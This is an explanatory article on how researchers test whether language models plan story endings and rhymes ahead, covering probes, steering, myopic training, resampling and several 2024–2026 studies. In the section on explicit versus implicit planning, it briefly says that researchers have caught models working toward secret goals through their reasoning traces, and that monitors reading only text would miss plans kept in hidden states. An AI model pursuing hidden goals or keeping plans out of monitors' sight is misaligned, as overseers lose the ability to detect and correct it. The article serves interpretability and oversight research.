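# Do language models plan ahead when they write stories and poems? How researchers test for it

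## What counts as planning ahead, and what a test must rule out

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, adds one, and repeats. Stories and poems written this way often stay coherent over long stretches. For example, a detective names a culprit whom earlier scenes hinted at, or a line of verse leads naturally to its rhyme. A human writer would often do this by choosing the ending first. To find out whether a language model does something comparable, researchers must test whether it represents later content before writing it, and whether that representation influences the words in between.

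### The dispute over "Once upon a time"

Part of the difficulty is the word "plan". Bill Benzon (2023), in *The idea that ChatGPT is simply “predicting” the next word is, at best, misleading*, objected to a common description of ChatGPT. He published the post on his blog and on LessWrong, a discussion forum.

When Benzon asked ChatGPT for stories, they kept following the same sequence of an opening situation, a disturbance, a plan, its execution and a celebration. Stephen Wolfram, the physicist and software developer, had said in a video that ChatGPT writes each word without a global plan. Benzon thought the recurring sequence was a loose global plan, because it determined what kinds of events had to happen but not the sentences describing them. He thought ChatGPT was already following a storytelling procedure when it wrote "Once upon a time", and that the procedure produced the phrase. He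 compared this to a jazz solo, in which the soloist does not know which notes are coming but knows when the solo has to end and plays accordingly. Benzon admitted that he did not know how the procedure worked.

The main objection in the thread was that ChatGPT has nowhere to keep a plan. A soloist can think ahead silently, whereas the model carries only the text from one token to the next. It has to redo after "Once upon a time" whatever it worked out after "Once upon a", and the result may differ. One commenter proposed writing the first half of a typical ChatGPT story by hand and letting ChatGPT finish it. ChatGPT will presumably give the story its usual shape even though it can't have planned the first half, so that shape may only reflect how stories usually go. Benzon answered that the model had at least read the first half and could complete it according to its own plan. Both sides expect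 the same outcome, so this test cannot decide between them.

Another commenter brought in the chain rule of probability. For a text of n tokens,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

Drawing one token at a time from the right-hand side gives the same spread of texts as drawing whole texts at once from the left. A model with good enough next-token probabilities will therefore write stories with fitting endings, however it arrives at those probabilities. That takes away much of the force of coherence as evidence for a plan. It does not show that there is no plan, because the next-token probabilities may themselves depend on where the text is heading. If c runs over the possible endings of a story, then

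P(next token | text so far) = Σ P(c | text so far) · P(next token | text so far, c),

and a model might reach the left-hand side by representing the candidate endings, or by some shortcut in which they play no part.

The hardest comparison for Benzon was a guessing game. A user asks ChatGPT to think of a number between 1 and 100, reply only "Ready", and then answer yes-or-no questions about the number. The commenter who proposed the game believed that no number has been chosen at "Ready", and that it takes shape during the questioning, so different questions could lead to a different number. If so, ChatGPT may also have no ending chosen when it writes "Once upon a time". Another commenter replied that each question gives the model new input, while a story continues without any. The proposer removed that difference by letting the model play both sides of the game. The other commenter still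 thought that the model would not have chosen a number at "Ready", unless it always takes its most probable token.

One commenter pointed out that ChatGPT was probably trained on ratings of whole answers as well as on next-token prediction. If stories that open with "Once" get better ratings, this training makes the model more likely to open with "Once" (the commenter's made-up example has the probability rising from 10 to 90 per cent). The model then chooses its first word because of what tends to follow many tokens later, but it doesn't need to look ahead while it writes.

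By the end, Benzon accepted that ChatGPT does next-token prediction throughout, and he now placed the plan in the weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and fixed afterwards. He wrote that the story pattern is smeared across them and that each prediction in effect reassembles it. This would explain why so many ChatGPT stories end in a celebration. But the weights are the same for every story, so they cannot by themselves hold the ending of a particular one, which is what people usually mean by a plan. One participant remarked that the two sides agreed about the computations and did not differ in their predictions. Another asked Benzon to translate "knows where it is going" into a claim about computation and to think of an experiment, which is roughly what researchers have since tried to do.

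### How a model writes

Each token starts out as a list of numbers, which a stack of layers transforms. The list at one token position after one layer is called a *hidden state*, or activation. In each layer, attention brings in information from the hidden states at the same position and earlier ones, never later ones, and a further network then computes on the result. The model uses the last layer's hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same story each time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so one prompt can give many stories.

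Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the arrangement as a recursion. In slightly simplified notation, let h(i, k) be the hidden state at position i after layer k, and let F be what layer k computes. Then

h(i, k) = F( h(1, k−1), …, h(i, k−1) ),

and h(i, 0) depends only on the token at position i. Unrolling the recursion leaves the first i tokens, the weights, and nothing else. The text up to a given point, prompt included, is the *prefix*. Together with the weights, the prefix fixes every hidden state up to that point.

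The commenters were right that the model has no private memory, but "from scratch" is an exaggeration. When "time" joins "Once upon a", the hidden states for the earlier words stay the same (in practice the software stores them instead of recomputing them), and the new position can draw on all of them through attention. If the model formed a representation of the ending while it processed the prompt, that representation would still be there, unchanged, on the last page, as long as the prompt stayed within the text the model can attend to.

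Sampling limits what such a representation can contain. Two stories sampled from the same prompt may name different culprits, even though the hidden states over the prompt were identical. Those states can encode a leaning, such as a 60 per cent chance of one suspect, but not the culprit a particular run will name, because that depends on random draws that have not happened yet. Greedy decoding removes the random draws, so the prompt determines the culprit, but the model still need not represent the culprit while it processes the prompt. Similarly, the thousandth digit of π is fixed before a program starts printing the digits, but the program does not hold that digit anywhere until it computes it.

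It also follows that a hidden state contains nothing that one could not in principle compute from the text, given the weights. Information theory puts a bound on it. If C is the culprit, x the prefix and h a hidden state that the model computes from x, then

I(C; h) ≤ I(C; x),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. No experiment will find a secret about the ending in h that is absent from x. An experiment can find work that the model has already done. The prefix may point to the doctor only after a long calculation, and it makes a difference whether the model has carried out that calculation by page three or carries it out on the last page, and whether it uses the result.

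### Tools for reading and changing hidden states

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property, such as the culprit's name, from hidden states. If the probe does better than chance on stories it wasn't trained on, the property is *decodable*.

*Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the hidden states while the model writes, to see how the text changes. For example, in *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) take the average hidden state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtract the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They then add a multiple of the difference to the hidden state at a single token of a new poem.

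*Activation patching* replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with the hidden state from another run. If the story then ends as it did in the other run, the state at that position and layer carried information that affects the ending.

### Four claims of rising strength

Someone who says that a model planned its ending may mean any of the following, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The later content is predictable from the text so far.
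2. The later content is decodable from the model's hidden states.
3. The model uses what the hidden states carry to produce the later content.
4. The same representation also shapes the words in between, so that they lead up to the later content.

Suppose a model writes a detective story with four suspects: a doctor, a gardener, a niece and a lawyer. The model names the doctor as the culprit on the last page, and a researcher examines page three.

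A reader who stops at page three of a detective story with four suspects may pick the culprit more than one time in four without knowing anything about the model's internal state. The prompt may have asked for a story about a respectable man with a secret, the doctor may have already lied about where he was, or this model's detective stories may often blame doctors. The reader's accuracy is a baseline for the tests that follow, and researchers can measure it with a *text-only predictor*, a classifier that gets only the text of the same prefix.

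Now the researcher trains a probe on page-three hidden states from many such stories, and the probe identifies the doctor. The hidden states encode the text, including the clues, so its prediction may depend on the same clues the reader sees. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the simpler example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, even though the task requires no planning.

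Probes themselves can also mislead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes evidence of what hidden states encode from evidence of what the model uses, and cites Hewitt and Liang's earlier finding that a flexible enough probe can score well by memorising labels. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, add that probing overestimates what is in the hidden states when the classifier learns to do the task itself, and that a score may mean little without a reasonable baseline. For the detective story, the natural baseline is the text-only predictor. If the probe beats a strong one, the model has probably worked out something by page three that the predictor could not extract from the words. The model may not use that information, though, since probes are known to pick up information that a model never uses.

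To test whether the model uses a representation, a researcher has to change it. For example, the researcher can steer the hidden states on page three away from the doctor and towards the niece, then let the model continue the story. If the niece turns out guilty far more often than after a random push of the same size, the representation affects the ending. Hanna and Ameisen require this kind of causal effect for *forward planning*: a representation in an input of n tokens must cause the model to output a specific token or concept at position n + k, with k greater than 1. Maar and colleagues use the term more loosely, for forming a representation of the later content at an earlier position, and consider the planning successful if that representation has a causal effect. The looser definition is more convenient because it also covers representations that the model forms but doesn't use.

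Suppose researchers push a model's internal state toward making the niece the culprit in a mystery story, and the ending changes to blame her. The model may still not have planned that ending. The push may have made it mention the niece in the next sentence, and the later pages may blame her because she now takes up so much of the text. In that case, the model could rely on what it had already written and would not need a lasting representation of the culprit.

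*Backward planning* means using the representation to choose the words that lead up to the later content. After steering, the middle pages would have to set up the niece's guilt, for example with an unexplained debt or a key that only she could have taken. Hanna and Ameisen give a much smaller example. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the correct article is "an" because the noun will be "accountant", which the model has yet to write. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", by contrast, the hidden state at "Texas" may already represent Austin, and deleting that information may stop the model from writing "Austin". But "is" would come next whatever the capital was, so the representation may affect the answer but doesn't affect the words leading up to it.

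Maar and colleagues also require the words in between to make the planned content more likely before they call backward planning successful. In the detective story, the new clues have to point to the niece; a change in the middle section under steering is not enough. Rhymed verse is easier to score than detective stories, which is one reason the best-known evidence concerns a planned rhyme in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and why Maar and colleagues built their metrics around couplets.

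The rival explanation at every step is *improvisation*, in which the model picks the culprit only when it has to name one. Suppose it writes on page three that the doctor washed his hands twice, simply because the detail is vivid. On the last page the story needs a culprit, and the model picks the doctor because the hand-washing makes him the best fit. A model that planned ahead would have chosen the doctor first and added the hand-washing as a clue, but the finished story could be identical word for word.

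### Plans in the open and plans out of sight

All of this concerns *implicit* planning, where the representation of later content is in the hidden states. Maar and colleagues call planning *explicit* when the model writes that representation out. Examples are an outline at the start of a story and a reasoning trace, the working that many recent models write before they answer. Once the model has written an outline, it is part of the prefix, and the model can follow it much as it would follow a user's instructions.

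In the 2023 thread, Benzon followed a commenter's suggestion and asked ChatGPT to make a plan, tell the story, and attach the plan at the end. ChatGPT wrote the plan first and then a story that matched it. A model can copy the structure of an outline in front of it and still improvise when there is none, so this result doesn't show that ChatGPT plans all its stories. The thread's optimists suspected that it does because its stories without an outline look much the same, but that similarity doesn't show it either.

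Whether a model plans in a written reasoning trace or only in its hidden states matters a lot for oversight. By reading these traces, researchers have caught models working towards secret goals, but anyone monitoring only the text would miss a plan in the hidden states. Hanna and Ameisen give this as a reason to keep measuring hidden planning, although they found little complex planning in the models they studied, which were from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family and had up to 14 billion parameters (weights).

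### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In 2024, Wu and colleagues compared two explanations for why training on next-token prediction would lead a model to represent anything beyond the next token. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even though it doesn't help predict the next token. Under *breadcrumbs*, the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and the same information happens to help later on.

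Pre-caching is possible because of the way training assigns credit. Training changes the weights so as to reduce a total error, ℓ = ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ, where ℓⱼ is the error of the prediction that the model makes at position j. A hidden state at position i can affect the errors at later positions too, since those positions attend to it. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is therefore a sum over pairs of positions:

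∇ℓ = Σ ∇ᵢ ℓⱼ, over all pairs with i ≤ j,

where ∇ᵢ concerns the weights as the model uses them at position i. Terms with i = j reward help with the immediate prediction. Terms with i < j reward preparation for later ones. Wu and colleagues deleted the terms with i < j and named the procedure *myopic training*. A myopic model can still attend to earlier hidden states, but nothing in its training rewards it for stocking them with material for later. The difference in error between an ordinary model and a myopic one, the myopia gap, then serves as a measure of pre-caching.

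The researchers checked the method on an artificial task that requires preparation. At most steps the model only has to repeat the number it has just read, but at random steps it has to output a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers. A two-layer model can hardly compute ten sines at once, but it can compute one sine as it reads each number and add them up when needed. When 30 per cent of steps required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, compared with 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Probes supported this explanation by finding the sine of each number in the ordinary model's hidden states at that number's position.

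The results were different on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a small model with the GPT-2 design (124 million parameters) on 4.6 million sequences of up to 64 tokens. Its prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) was 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier positions at all had an error of 5.33. Myopic training therefore raised the error by only 0.12, compared with more than 2 for removing access to earlier positions. At this size, breadcrumbs seemed to explain nearly all of the benefit of using earlier positions. But pre-caching became more important as models got larger in Pythia, a family of models that they tested from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

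In 2026, Rofin and colleagues found that the gap between ordinary and myopic training was wider on stories. They trained tiny models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's tales written by GPT-4, and got an error of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The two studies used different models and texts, so their figures are not exactly comparable, but a gap of 0.76 suggests that writing stories requires more preparation than the GPT-2 result implied. Probes for grammar recovered parts of speech and syntactic relations about equally well from both kinds of model, but pre-caching did seem to help the ordinary models represent how far into the full story a 64-token excerpt came from.

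Information that a model stores for later use need not be *about* later content. In a further experiment, Rofin and colleagues trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places ahead from a hidden state in Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. They then examined which features, or directions in the hidden states that stand for recognisable concepts, the map relied on. If look-ahead came from pre-caching, the map should rely on features that mainly affect later predictions, but it relied more on features that mainly affect the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. They conclude that look-ahead in language models arises because different positions need similar information, and not from implicit planning.

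The conclusion goes further than the experiment supports, because a plan can itself be a breadcrumb. Suppose the hidden states on page three of a story encode that the doctor is guilty, and the next sentence has him washing his hands because of it. The same representation then helps the model write both the next word and the last page, which is how backward planning works. In Hanna and Ameisen's sentence, the representation of "accountant" likewise helps produce "an" and then "accountant". Showing that a representation helps with the next token therefore doesn't settle whether the model is planning. The experiment also looked across only five tokens of general text, which is a short horizon, and few of those stretches will have contained a rhyme or a culprit to prepare for.

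## What the finished text can show

Some tests of planning need no access to hidden states. In *resampling*, a researcher might stop the detective story at page three, have the model continue that prefix 100 times, and count how often each suspect turns out guilty. If the doctor is guilty in 60 of the 100 continuations, then p(doctor | x) is about 0.6, where p(c | x) is the probability that the model's continuation of prefix x ends in outcome c. The counts estimate how strongly the prefix determines the ending for this model.

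### Continuing a text many times

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, resampled at every token. They let a model write one answer, then go back through it. At each position they try the tokens that the model was reasonably likely to have written there, sample a batch of continuations after each, and have a language model extract the outcome. In simplified form,

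o(t) = Σ p(w | text before t) · o(t, w),

where o(t, w) is the spread of outcomes after token w at position t, and o(t) is the average over the possible tokens.

They tested GPT-3.5 this way on seven tasks and found many *forking tokens*, single tokens after which the likely outcome changes sharply. In one quiz question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, where nearly all the probability moved to a wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were punctuation marks or spaces.

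Bigelow and colleagues give a made-up example for stories. "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a spaceship" should obviously lead to different stories. It would be more surprising if "Billy woke up in a" led to a summer holiday and "Billy woke up in the" led to science fiction. They think such forks might suggest that models don't plan their responses but in effect determine the outcome as they sample each token.

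That inference is only partly sound. Since o(t) is an average over the possible tokens, the outcome can jump at "the" only if it was still open before that word. A fork therefore rules out an earlier commitment to one ending. But the model may already have represented both endings in its hidden states, each with its own preferred wording, so that sampling "the" selected one of them.

Small samples can also produce false forks. With n continuations, the standard error of an estimated probability p is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 0.5, that is 11 percentage points for 20 continuations and 5 for 100. *Forking Fast* (2026) reports that with heavy resampling, the outcome distribution becomes smooth at almost every position, and that the remaining sharp changes are the real forks.

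A model can be uncertain about the next word even when the outcome is settled. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a long maths solution in which the researchers picked ten points based on the model's uncertainty about the next token. Six of them were in a late stretch where every sampled continuation reached the right answer, so the model was only choosing between interchangeable wordings.

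### A ceiling for every probe

Resampling also gives an upper limit on what a probe can achieve. Since the prefix x fixes the hidden state, a probe makes the same guess g(x) every time it sees that prefix, whichever culprit the run goes on to sample. The guess is right with probability p(g(x) | x), which can't be larger than the probability of the most likely culprit. Averaging over all the prefixes in the test gives

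accuracy ≤ average over x of max p(c | x),

where the maximum is over the possible outcomes c. The same limit holds for every layer, for a probe of any size, and for a text-only predictor.

Suppose that at page three the doctor and the niece each have a 50 per cent chance of being guilty. No reading of the hidden state can then predict the sampled culprit more than half the time, even if the model represents both suspects and their odds perfectly. With a 90/10 split, the ceiling is 90 per cent. If a test set contains equal numbers of both kinds of story, the ceiling for the whole set is 70 per cent.

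A probe can score near the ceiling without having found anything. If every story leans 90/10 towards the doctor, a probe that always answers "doctor" scores 90 per cent, which is the ceiling. If half the stories lean 90/10 towards the doctor and half lean 90/10 towards the niece, the ceiling is still 90 per cent, but a constant answer scores only 50. Only the second set can show that a probe has found something.

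Researchers can estimate the ceiling on a probe's accuracy by continuing a story several times and taking the share of the most frequent ending, but this estimate tends to be too high. If two endings are equally likely, the more frequent one will, by chance, make up 62 per cent of ten continuations on average, and 54 per cent of 100. Researchers can remove this bias by using half of the continuations to pick the leading ending and the other half to measure its share. If a probe still beats the ceiling by more than chance allows, the most likely explanation is a leak, such as the same run appearing in both the training and the test data.

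The ceiling on accuracy applies to predicting which ending a run will sample. A probe could instead predict the probability of each ending, and a perfect one would give 50/50 for the first story. Under greedy decoding, the ceiling is 100 per cent because each prefix has only one continuation.

### One hundred predicted endings

*Spoiler Alert* (Sui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures narrative tension by how often a language model fails to predict a story's ending. The researchers stop the story at sentence boundaries between 10 and 99 per cent of the way through, skipping those that follow very short sentences. At each stop they give the text so far to the open model Qwen3-32B and ask it to describe how the story ends. They sample 100 separate answers at a high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, compares each answer with the real continuation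 and accepts or rejects it. The *no-rate* is the share rejected, so it is 0.85 if 85 of the 100 answers are rejected. The story's score is the average no-rate across the stops.

The researchers applied this method to short stories from *The New Yorker*, two collections of amateur stories, and stories by ten language models that ranked highly on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark.

| Source of stories | Stories | Mean no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth |
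|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Tell Me a Story (amateur) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| StoryStar (amateur) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten language models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 |

The difference is largest near the end. In the last fifth, 79 per cent of forecasts matched for the models' stories, compared with 39 per cent for those from *The New Yorker*. In one story by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a film star hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop whose owner is unimpressed. About 64 per cent of the way through, the owner offers him tea in the back room, and the no-rate falls to 0.29.

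Story length doesn't explain the ordering, because *The New Yorker* had the highest no-rate in the last fifth in every length band. The judge is a weaker point, because the main text describes a strict standard that rules out vague similarity, whereas the prompt in the appendix accepts similar events or a matching emotional arc. A lenient judge lowers every no-rate, so the comparison between groups is more reliable than the absolute values. In a check on six model-written stories, the judge agreed with human readers on 68 per cent of the endings on which two readers agreed. It agreed with them least late in the stories, where the readers agreed with each other most. The forecaster is also a language model, and it may predict other models' endings more easily because it tends to write similar ones.

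Forecasting an ending is different from generating one. Qwen3-32B summarises the ending of a story it didn't write, without writing the events in between, so its mistakes depend on Qwen3 as well as on the story. To find out how open the bookshop ending was for Claude, a researcher would have to let Claude continue its own story many times and see how often each ending comes up. For a story in *The New Yorker* there is no such probability to estimate, because nobody can rerun the author.

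The no-rate would not give the ceiling even if the forecaster's predictions matched the author model's odds exactly. Suppose the ending is the doctor 90 per cent of the time and the niece 10 per cent, and the forecaster predicts them at the same rates. Its forecast would match the sampled ending with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, below the ceiling of 0.90, which it would reach by always predicting the doctor.

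Sui and colleagues also compared stories written with and without an explicit plan. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote straight from 32 prompts, the mean no-rate was 0.606 overall and 0.137 in the last fifth. When it first wrote a detailed plan of what each part of the story should reveal or withhold, and then wrote from that plan, the rates rose to 0.749 and 0.340. The forecaster saw only the stories, not the plans. The prompt for the planned stories also asked for sustained tension, so the plan may not be the only cause of the rise. Still, the stories that certainly had a plan were harder to forecast, so the predictability of an ending is poor evidence of whether the model planned it.

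### Predictability after post-training

Post-training is the series of steps that turns a raw language model into an assistant. One step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Another is direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) measured how post-training changes the predictability of stories. They used two families of open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, which have public checkpoints from before and after each step.

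Each checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The raw model of the other family then read them, and the researchers calculated its average surprise per token,

S = −(1/n) · Σ log q(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where q is the probability that the reading model gave to the token that actually came next. For Zephyr, S fell from 2.105 to 1.581 after supervised fine-tuning, a drop of 24.9 per cent. In terms of probability, the reader's typical (geometric mean) guess at the next token rose from about 12 to 21 per cent. After preference optimisation the stories were 24.0 per cent less surprising than the raw model's. For OLMo-2 the drops were smaller, between 7.0 and 9.2 per cent. Nearly all of the change came with supervised fine-tuning.

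The test used only small models, ten prompts and stories of at most 220 tokens, some of which stop mid-sentence. Surprise per token also doesn't measure how predictable an ending is, since a story can have unusual sentences and an obvious outcome. But the result fits the low no-rates of the assistant models that Sui and colleagues tested.

When a model's stories are predictable, it is easier to produce false evidence of planning, even by accident. Suppose 90 per cent of the stories end in a celebration, and resampling puts the ceiling on prediction accuracy at 95 per cent. A probe that always predicts "celebration" would be right 90 per cent of the time, even many paragraphs before the ending, which could be mistaken for evidence of long-range planning. Information about a particular story in the hidden states could add at most five percentage points, and a predictor that uses only the text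 may gain most of those from a few cues. Researchers need stories whose endings differ a lot between prompts but little between continuations of the same prefix.

Raising the temperature is not an easy way to get them, because it tends to make the endings from a single prefix vary more, which lowers the ceiling, and it can damage the stories. When Nik Khah and Bahreini raised Zephyr's temperature from 1.0 to 1.3, surprise went up by 0.77 per token. In blind ratings of coherence, they gave four of the resulting stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5, and gave all four ordinary stories 5. Asking the model for an improbable story left surprise roughly unchanged.

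### Toy tasks that need a choice in advance

Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, give reasons to doubt that next-token training teaches planning well. They start from jokes such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because "sneakers" connects "shoes" with "spies".

Their task Sibling Discovery has the same structure. An artificial family tree has 5 parents with 500 children each. The model sees examples of two siblings followed by their parent, and has to produce new examples. The natural method is to choose a parent, then two of its children, and write the parent down last. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training instead teaches the model to look up the parent that the two siblings share, because both siblings are already in the text when it learns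 to predict the parent. This shortcut is easy to learn, and once the model has learned it, training on the last token no longer pushes it to choose a parent in advance.

The model must then learn which second child can follow which first child. If there are m parents with n children each, learning which children belong to which parent requires on the order of m·n examples, or 2,500 here. Learning the sibling pairs directly requires on the order of m·n², or 1.25 million. The main experiment supplied 50,000 examples.

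In Triangle Discovery, the model must find three points that are all connected to one another in a network it has learned. In two further tasks, it lists links in scrambled order that can be rearranged to form a circle or a line. Nagarajan and colleagues loosely compare this to working out how a story's conflict will resolve. A model's score is the share of its outputs that are valid, absent from the training data, and different from one another.

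One study compared ordinary training with a multi-token method in which the model predicts the whole answer at once, with dummy tokens in place of the earlier part of the answer. The study combined this method with next-token training, and the model still wrote one token at a time when tested. On Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma, the multi-token method raised scores on all of the study's four tasks, by a factor of nearly five on Sibling and Triangle Discovery. The gain was small or absent in a much smaller model. A small diffusion model, which fills in all the tokens together over many steps, scored up to five times as high as a next-token model of similar size.

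The next-token models lost points mainly for repeating training examples and less often for invalid answers. If the explanation is right, they could produce valid output on a task that requires planning without having learned to plan.

One check supports that explanation. Next-token training did better when the parent came first in the examples, which made planning unnecessary. But it still did much worse than multi-token training did with the original order, so a failure to plan can't account for the whole difference.

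Nagarajan and colleagues added randomness to the input. They put a string of random letters in front of every training example and gave the model new strings at test time. The outputs varied even under greedy decoding. They suggest that a random string at the start may help the model settle several connected choices together instead of one by one. Because the random draw is part of the prefix, the hidden states could in principle contain the final choice before the first word of the answer.

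Nagarajan and colleagues argue that a method that fails on a minimal task will also fail on more complex ones. That seems too strong for large models, which are trained on vast numbers of jokes and couplets, because the researchers themselves expect the gap between next-token and multi-token training to shrink with more data. Their argument also covers only supervised training, whereas current assistants learn from ratings of whole answers as well. On a more realistic task, summarising news articles, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied on one dataset and had an inconsistent effect on another. The toy tasks show that next-token training can be an inefficient way to learn planning, but they don't show whether a model with far more training has learned it anyway.

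### Why a good ending or rhyme is not enough

A model that plans its rhymes and one that improvises them can produce the same couplets equally often. Suppose the first line of a couplet ends in "night", and a model follows it with "and then she reached across to dim the light" in 60 per cent of runs and "the creaking staircase gave her quite a fright" in the other 40 per cent. A model that plans could choose "light" 60 per cent of the time and then write words that lead to it. A model that improvises could write "and then she reached across to dim the" 60 per cent of the time before choosing a rhyme, and then add "light" because it fits.

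This holds for any text. Let x be the prefix, m the words in the middle and c the ending or rhyme. Then

p(c | x) · p(m | x, c) = p(m | x) · p(c | x, m).

By the definition of conditional probability, the probability of a particular middle and ending occurring together can be calculated by starting with either one. The same probabilities therefore fit a model that chooses the ending first and a model that chooses the middle first. Researchers can estimate these probabilities better by collecting more stories or resampling from more points, but they cannot tell from them which order the model used.

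A high success rate at rhyming is also weak evidence of planning. Suppose 20 words rhyme with "night" and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of fitting a line written without planning the rhyme. The chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. With only two possible rhymes it would be 19 per cent, so a model that regularly succeeded with rare rhymes would have to be choosing earlier words that leave room for them. It might do that by representing the rhyme word in advance, or it might have learned which phrases usually leave room for a rhyme without representing any particular word in advance.

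## Predicting a story's character before the first word

Researchers also look for a story's character in the model's hidden states, because the finished story does not show when the model settled on that character. In a simple experiment, they ask a model for a story with an animal in it and try to predict the animal from the hidden states before the model has written a word. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, did this with eight open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They concluded that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt.

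The researchers tried to predict six properties, of which only the animal concerns the content of a story. The others were the length of a response, the number of steps in a maths solution, the option a model would pick after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer to a hard question would be right, and whether it would correctly accept or reject a factual claim.

### From prompts to labelled hidden states

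Each prompt gives the model the opening sentence of a story and asks for one more sentence that introduces a new animal character. The openings come from TinyStories and from ROCStories, a collection of short everyday stories. In one example, the opening is about a big car named Dependable, and the model continues with Dependable cruising down the highway when "a chatty parrot" turns up. "Parrot" is the tenth word of the model's sentence, so this example tests planning over a much shorter distance than a whole story.

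Four of the models were fine-tuned to follow instructions: Llama 2 Chat, Llama 3 Instruct, Mistral Instruct and Qwen2 Instruct. The other four were the base versions of the same models, without that fine-tuning. Base models do not reliably follow instructions, so their prompt contained four worked examples, which introduced an owl, a rabbit, a puppy and a squirrel.

For each prompt, Dong and colleagues did the following:

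1. They ran the model over the prompt and stored the hidden states from every layer at the point where the model is about to write its first word.
2. They let the model write its sentence with greedy decoding.
3. They recorded the animal, and discarded the sentence if it had no animal, more than one, or one in the first two words.
4. They kept the sentences with that model's four most frequent animals, and balanced the set so that each animal made up a quarter of it.

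Discarding stories that name the animal early stops a probe from scoring well just by detecting the token the model is about to write. Because the stories are balanced across animals, a probe that always gives the same answer scores only 25 per cent.

The researchers also made extra examples by cutting sentences off several tokens before the animal and storing the hidden states at the cut. They put all versions of a sentence in the same part of the data, so a probe could not train on one version and be tested on another. But the extra examples make the task easier, because "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a" gives more clues about the animal than the prompt does. The appendix describes a single dataset with both kinds of example, so the main scores may partly reflect hidden states from late in the sentence.

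### Training a probe and choosing the best one

The probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. It takes a hidden state h and computes

z = max(0, W₁h + b₁), q = softmax(W₂z + b₂),

where the maximum applies to each number separately, and softmax turns the last four numbers into probabilities for the four animals. Training adjusts W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ to reduce the average of −log q(correct animal). The language model's own weights stay the same throughout.

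Dong and colleagues used 60 per cent of the examples for training, 20 per cent for validation and 20 per cent for testing. They tried eleven sizes of z, from 1 to 1,024 numbers, on every layer, which makes 352 combinations for a model with 32 layers. They reported the test score of the best combination, averaged over three random seeds.

A search that large needs a validation set. If a test set has 200 examples and the probes have learned nothing, each scores 25 per cent on average, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points, but the best of 352 independent probes would score about 34 per cent by luck. To avoid mistaking luck for accuracy, a researcher picks the best probe by its validation score and then uses the test examples only to measure that probe's accuracy.

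The score is F1, which combines two quantities. For foxes, precision P is the share of the probe's "fox" answers that are right, and recall R is the share of actual foxes that it finds. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

averaged over the four animals. With balanced classes it comes out close to plain accuracy, so the baseline is again 25 per cent.

### What the probes found

The probes beat the 25 per cent baseline for both base and fine-tuned models. They also beat it when Dong and colleagues trained them on one collection of stories and tested them on the other, for example training on TinyStories and testing on ROCStories. Performance on character choice levelled off once z reached a size of about 32, and larger probes sometimes overfitted.

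The animal was easiest to predict from the later layers. The signal appeared there suddenly in some models and built up gradually in others. Response length was easiest to predict from the middle layers.

Dong and colleagues studied the effect of model size using ten fine-tuned models from four families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models gave better predictions within each family, but not always across families. The trend line for character choice has a slope of 0.019. If the size axis is logarithmic, as is usual, F1 rises by between 0.03 and 0.11 over the whole range, depending on the base of the logarithm.

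So small a gain is hard to interpret. Each model had its own four animals, and it is easier to use a story's setting to tell fish, owls, cows and puppies apart than to tell apart four kinds of woodland animal. Larger models also have more layers, so the search had more chances to find a good probe. A text-only predictor for each model would show whether its animals were easier to guess.

Dong and colleagues also tested how well the animal could be predicted at different points in the sentence. They divided the text before the animal into equal parts and, at each dividing point, applied the probe they had already trained. Accuracy was high at the start, dropped in the middle and recovered near the animal. They suggest that a model begins with an overview of its response, then concentrates on writing token by token, and that the animal becomes clearer again as context accumulates.

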